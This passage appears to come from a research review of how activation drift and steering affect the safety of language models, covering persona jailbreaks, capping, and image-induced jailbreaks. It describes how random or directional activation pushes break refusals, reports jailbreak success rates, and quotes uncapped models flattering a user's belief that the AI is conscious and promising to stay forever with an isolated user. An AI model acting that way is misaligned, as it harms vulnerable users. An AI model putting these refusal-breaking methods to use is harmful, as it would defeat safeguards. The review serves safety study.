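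On the other hand, capping never pushes a token beyond a value typical of ordinary replies. Capped Qwen was still willing to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, although it suggested ethical alternatives or refused when the user asked for something illegal. That looks more like the assistant playing a role than a model that refuses everything. Capping the model on plain harmful questions, with no jailbreak, would help show whether capping does more than correct drift. The model drifts little on such questions, so if the rate of harmful replies fell well below its usual 0.5% to 4.5%, capping would be adding safety that the undrifted model didn't have.

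Another problem is that Lu and colleagues measure drift at the middle layer, about layer 32 in Qwen, but cap activations from layer 46 onward. Capping later layers can't change the middle layer's activations while the model processes a given text. The capped conversation that they report stayed in the Assistant range must therefore have done so because the capped model wrote different replies, which produced different activations at the middle layer. The experiment shows that something along the axis in later layers affects behavior, but it does not directly manipulate the quantity used to measure drift. Activations along the axis at the middle and later layers are probably closely related, because each layer adds to the same residual stream and Lu and colleagues built the axis in the same way at every layer.

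### Replayed conversations

The persona jailbreaks change a model's behavior abruptly, so to study gradual drift, Lu and colleagues replayed whole conversations, sending the same user messages to a capped model. In one, a user comes to believe that Qwen is conscious and mentions that relatives are worried. The uncapped model tells the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind," while the capped model hedges and nudges the user toward healthier behavior. In another, uncapped Qwen promises to stay forever with a user who has stopped talking to other people. Capped Qwen still offers comfort but suggests real-world connections. Capped Llama also recognizes the signs of serious distress in the conversation where uncapped Llama endorsed leaving the world behind.

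These replays are the most direct restoration tests of drift in long conversations, and the results are encouraging. But by the last turn, the capped model's context includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, and those replies are better than the uncapped model's. The better replies alone might be enough to keep the model behaving safely without further capping.

Researchers could swap transcripts to separate the effect of capping activations during the final answer from the effect of the better replies that capping produced earlier in the conversation. In one test, they would give a model the original conversation, including the bad replies, and cap its activations only during the final answer. If this prevents the harm, the activations at that point matter. In the other test, they would give an uncapped model the conversation produced with capping. If that model also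 answers well, much of the benefit comes from the earlier text.

*Many Are My Names* reports a similar test in Gemma 3 4B, using a single sparse-autoencoder feature that makes the model speak as an immersed character. The feature was active in 4.3% of the default assistant's samples, but in up to 23% when the user expressed stress. The replies then sometimes included theatrical language and stage directions. Suppressing the feature moved such replies back toward the assistant's usual manner. This is a rare restoration test with a natural trigger, but theatrical replies aren't necessarily unsafe. This feature and ten others like it also moved activations along an assistant-persona direction more than randomly chosen features did, but that comparison measured movement in the activations, not changes in behavior.

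### Random shifts of refused requests

Gao and colleagues took harmful requests that Vicuna-7B refused more than 99% of the time and shifted the model's activations a distance $r$ in a random direction. Refusals became less common at all four layers they plotted. At the first layer, refusals fell most sharply between $r = 10$ and $r = 20$, and deeper layers needed larger shifts. They interpret the sharp fall as the edge of the safety boundary.

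The scoring makes this hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues look for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a meaningless reply without such a phrase counts as a successful jailbreak. Their example replies to a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities are also erratic. At $r = 30$ the model complied, at $r = 80$ it refused in a broken sentence, and at $r = 100$ it began a slide presentation on the subject. A model that has left a safe region should not start refusing again as it moves further away.

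Rescaling could also explain the effect without a boundary. Later layers rescale the residual stream by its size before using it. Suppose an activation has length 20, and we add a perpendicular vector of length 40. The total length becomes $\sqrt{20^2 + 40^2} \approx 44.7$. After rescaling to the original length, everything the activation contained, including any refusal signal, is at 45% of its former strength. The direction of the added vector hardly matters. Rescaling could also explain why deeper layers need larger shifts, since activations usually grow longer with depth.

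Still, the reply at $r = 30$ began "alright, here's a script that can exploit vulnerabilities", which is fluent and on topic. At least in that case, the model stopped refusing while it could still write fluently. Refusal may simply be more fragile than fluency, which would be a safety problem even if there is no boundary.

### Confining activations

Gao and colleagues also tried to undo the movement. Their method replaces a coordinate $x$ with

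$$x' = \mu + \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a mean computed from 400 harmful requests, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings found by an automated search. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a coordinate 0.2 above the mean hardly changes, while one 10 above the mean ends up only 2 above it. The search mostly selected low and middle layers, such as layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna.

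In Vicuna, confinement raised the refusal rate from 5% to 98% for attacks that append an optimized string to each request, and from 28% to 92% for PAIR. It raised the rate only from 2.5% to 21% for AutoDAN, an attack that generates readable prompts. Gao and colleagues report that after confinement, the activations for every type of jailbreak lay entirely inside the ball that contains 80% of the harmful requests. About four in five AutoDAN attacks therefore still worked even though their activations were back in the region.

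The formula doesn't depend on whether a request is harmful, so it also pulls harmless requests toward the same mean. Vicuna still answered ordinary questions, and its average quality rating rose slightly, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. Being close to the mean therefore can't be enough by itself to trigger a refusal.

Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Vicuna to its unclear safety boundary. Their results for Llama 2, which had safety training, can't show whether this explanation holds for AutoDAN, because Llama 2 already refused 98% of those attacks without confinement.

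### Removing the shift caused by an image

In models that accept images, researchers can test the effect of drift by undoing the shift that an image causes in the activations, with the text-only request as the baseline. Liu, Shang and colleagues measured how a meaningless image shifted the activation at the last token, then subtracted that shift from the activations for requests with real images. The share of unsafe answers from LLaVA 7B fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, eliminating about 98% of the increase over the text-only rate of 1.9%. Accuracy on science questions dropped only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

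The results for blank images are less informative. The activation with a blank image is the text-only activation plus the shift. Subtracting the full shift therefore leaves the text-only activation, so the model behaves much as it does without an image. This confirms that the shift matters but can't show which part of it matters.

Wei and colleagues remove only the part of the shift that lies along their jailbreak direction $d$. If $s$ is the projection of the shift onto $d$, the corrected activation is $h - s\,d$. Its projection onto $d$ is

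$$d^\top(h - s\,d) = d^\top h - d^\top(h - h_{\text{text}}) = d^\top h_{\text{text}},$$

which is exactly the value for the same request without the image. The method does this before the model writes its first word, and only if the cosine between the shift and $d$ is above 0.2. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the ideal restoration test.

The table shows the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on three sets of harmful requests. Each request came with a generated image related to it. All results are for LLaVA 7B, and Wei and colleagues ran both methods.

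| Intervention | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 39.3 |
| Shift from a meaningless image removed (Liu, Shang and colleagues' method) | 73.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 |
| Jailbreak component removed | 12.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 |

Liu, Shang and colleagues' method did much worse in Wei and colleagues' tests than in the original study. One likely reason is that the original study used harmless images, and a correction based on a meaningless image can't remove whatever a picture of a weapon adds. The settings may also have differed, since the method halved the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, in Wei and colleagues' tests but caused little damage in the original study. Removing only the jailbreak component lowered that score from 32.1 to 31.6.

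In their main results, Wei and colleagues compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one that sees the same images. Comparing the corrected model with the text-only rate would show whether the correction restores the model's usual safety or goes beyond it. Correcting one component at many layers can have a larger total effect than the image did, even if each correction is exact.

In an induction test, they also pushed harmful requests that LLaVA had refused along the jailbreak direction, and 67.7% to 80.1% became successful jailbreaks. Gao and colleagues broke refusals with random pushes, so interpreting this result requires a comparison with random pushes of the same size, which the main results don't provide. The restoration result is less open to this objection, because random damage is unlikely to make a model refuse more harmful requests while leaving its other abilities almost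 unchanged.

### A specific direction, distance or general damage

If a specific direction causes the failures, pushing the activations along it should have much more effect than a random push of the same size. If distance itself is the cause, all directions should do similar harm at the same distance, even a push further toward the Assistant. If the pushes cause failures by damaging the model in general, direction should also matter little, but the model should lose other abilities along with its refusals.

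The image experiments suggest that jailbreaks depend on movement in a specific direction more than on total distance. For successful jailbreaks, the cosine between the image's shift and the jailbreak direction was usually above 0.3. At 0.3, removing the component along that direction leaves the activation about 95% as far from its text-only position, because $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.954$. Yet removing this component reduced jailbreaks on HADES by 84%. A good control would be to shorten the whole shift by 5% without changing its direction. If distance were the cause, this should work equally well, which is hard to believe.

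Random controls give similar results for other behaviors. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its output in code formatting marks. One direction removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect.

Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward abstaining rather than giving a wrong answer, and used a random direction with the same side effect as a control. They separated wrong answers that varied between attempts from wrong answers that a model repeated. On the varying answers, steering increased abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while the random direction increased them by only 7, 9 and 1 points. On the repeated answers, the chosen direction added 2 to 5 points.

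When Sadeghi and Becker pushed harder, the random direction also changed many of the uncertain answers, and they conclude that any push changes such answers. Refusals may work similarly. Almost any disturbance could make a model comply with a request it barely refuses, so a study that uses mostly borderline requests will make every direction look powerful. Reporting firm and borderline refusals separately would reduce this problem.

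The cause may also differ between attacks. An optimized string of odd characters might mask the refusal signal, much like Gao and colleagues' random shifts, while an image seems to change a particular component. The persona experiments had no random control, so they do not show which mechanism applies. Capping preserved benchmark scores, though, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain its effect.

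### Directions that detect but don't control

A drift score can predict unsafe behavior very well and still be useless for preventing it. Galeone and colleagues put 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things to Gemma 2 2B. The difference between the two groups' mean activations separated them with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding this direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, although it should have made the model more cautious, as if it were dealing with something invented.

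The detection direction was almost perpendicular to one that promotes the opening words of a refusal, with a cosine of −0.06. Galeone and colleagues took another detection direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, and rotated it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They compared angles on only 20 invented and 20 real questions, too few to show that the rotation itself caused the improvement.

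They warn against using the cosine to predict whether a direction will steer. For the code formatting, a detector built from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that steered successfully. Many different directions can separate two groups perfectly, so the angle of any one of them is weak evidence of whether it will steer.

Sadeghi and Becker found a milder version of the same problem. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference-of-means direction when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with difference of means on three behaviors, and for each behavior, whichever method detected it better gave the worse steering direction. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

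*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared steering across 36 sets of questions about behavior and personality in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. Good separation is therefore a sign, on average, that steering will be more reliable, but Galeone and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee control.

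Much of the difference may come from what the researchers contrasted to find each direction. Galeone and colleagues compared questions about invented and real things, and the model often answered both, so their direction captures a difference between inputs. Braun compared answers that show a behavior with answers that don't, and Wei and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with refusals. A direction built from a difference in behavior is more likely to control that behavior. The Assistant Axis is closer to this second group, since Lu and colleagues built it from the models' replies. They also tested it by steering, which is better evidence than how they built it.

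### Pushes outside the natural range

Even a successful steering experiment may reveal little about drift if it moves activations much farther than conversations do. The later layers learned to process activations that occur naturally, and an activation far outside that range can trigger behavior that no ordinary conversation would.

The effect of a large push also can't be scaled down to estimate the effect of a small one. In Galeone and colleagues' formatting experiment, the model used the formatting marks every time at steering strengths below 2.5 and never at strengths above 3.5. Someone who tested only a strength of 5 and assumed a proportional effect would predict that a strength of 1 removes a fifth of the marks, but it removes none. Natural drift of size 1 would be harmless in such a case.

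Steering can also produce a combination of values that never occurs in practice, even if each value is ordinary on its own. A conversation about grief changes thousands of coordinates together, while steering changes one direction and leaves the others where they were. Capping has the same problem, because it combines the Assistant's usual projection with whatever other changes the jailbreak made to the activation. Capped models still answer coherently, which suggests that the later layers can handle this combination.

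Steering is better evidence about drift when researchers test several strengths, including the range that real conversations produce. Wei and colleagues found that jailbreaks became steadily rarer as they removed more of the jailbreak component. They never removed more than the image had added, so their changes were no larger than the natural shift along that direction.

A similar test for long conversations would have to define the undrifted value differently, because a conversation has no text-only equivalent. Researchers could send the user's final message alone, record its projection, and then set the projection to that value in the full conversation. This works if the message is a self-contained request. A short follow-up question may mean nothing without the history, so researchers would first need to rewrite it as a complete request, and the rewriting might move the activations.
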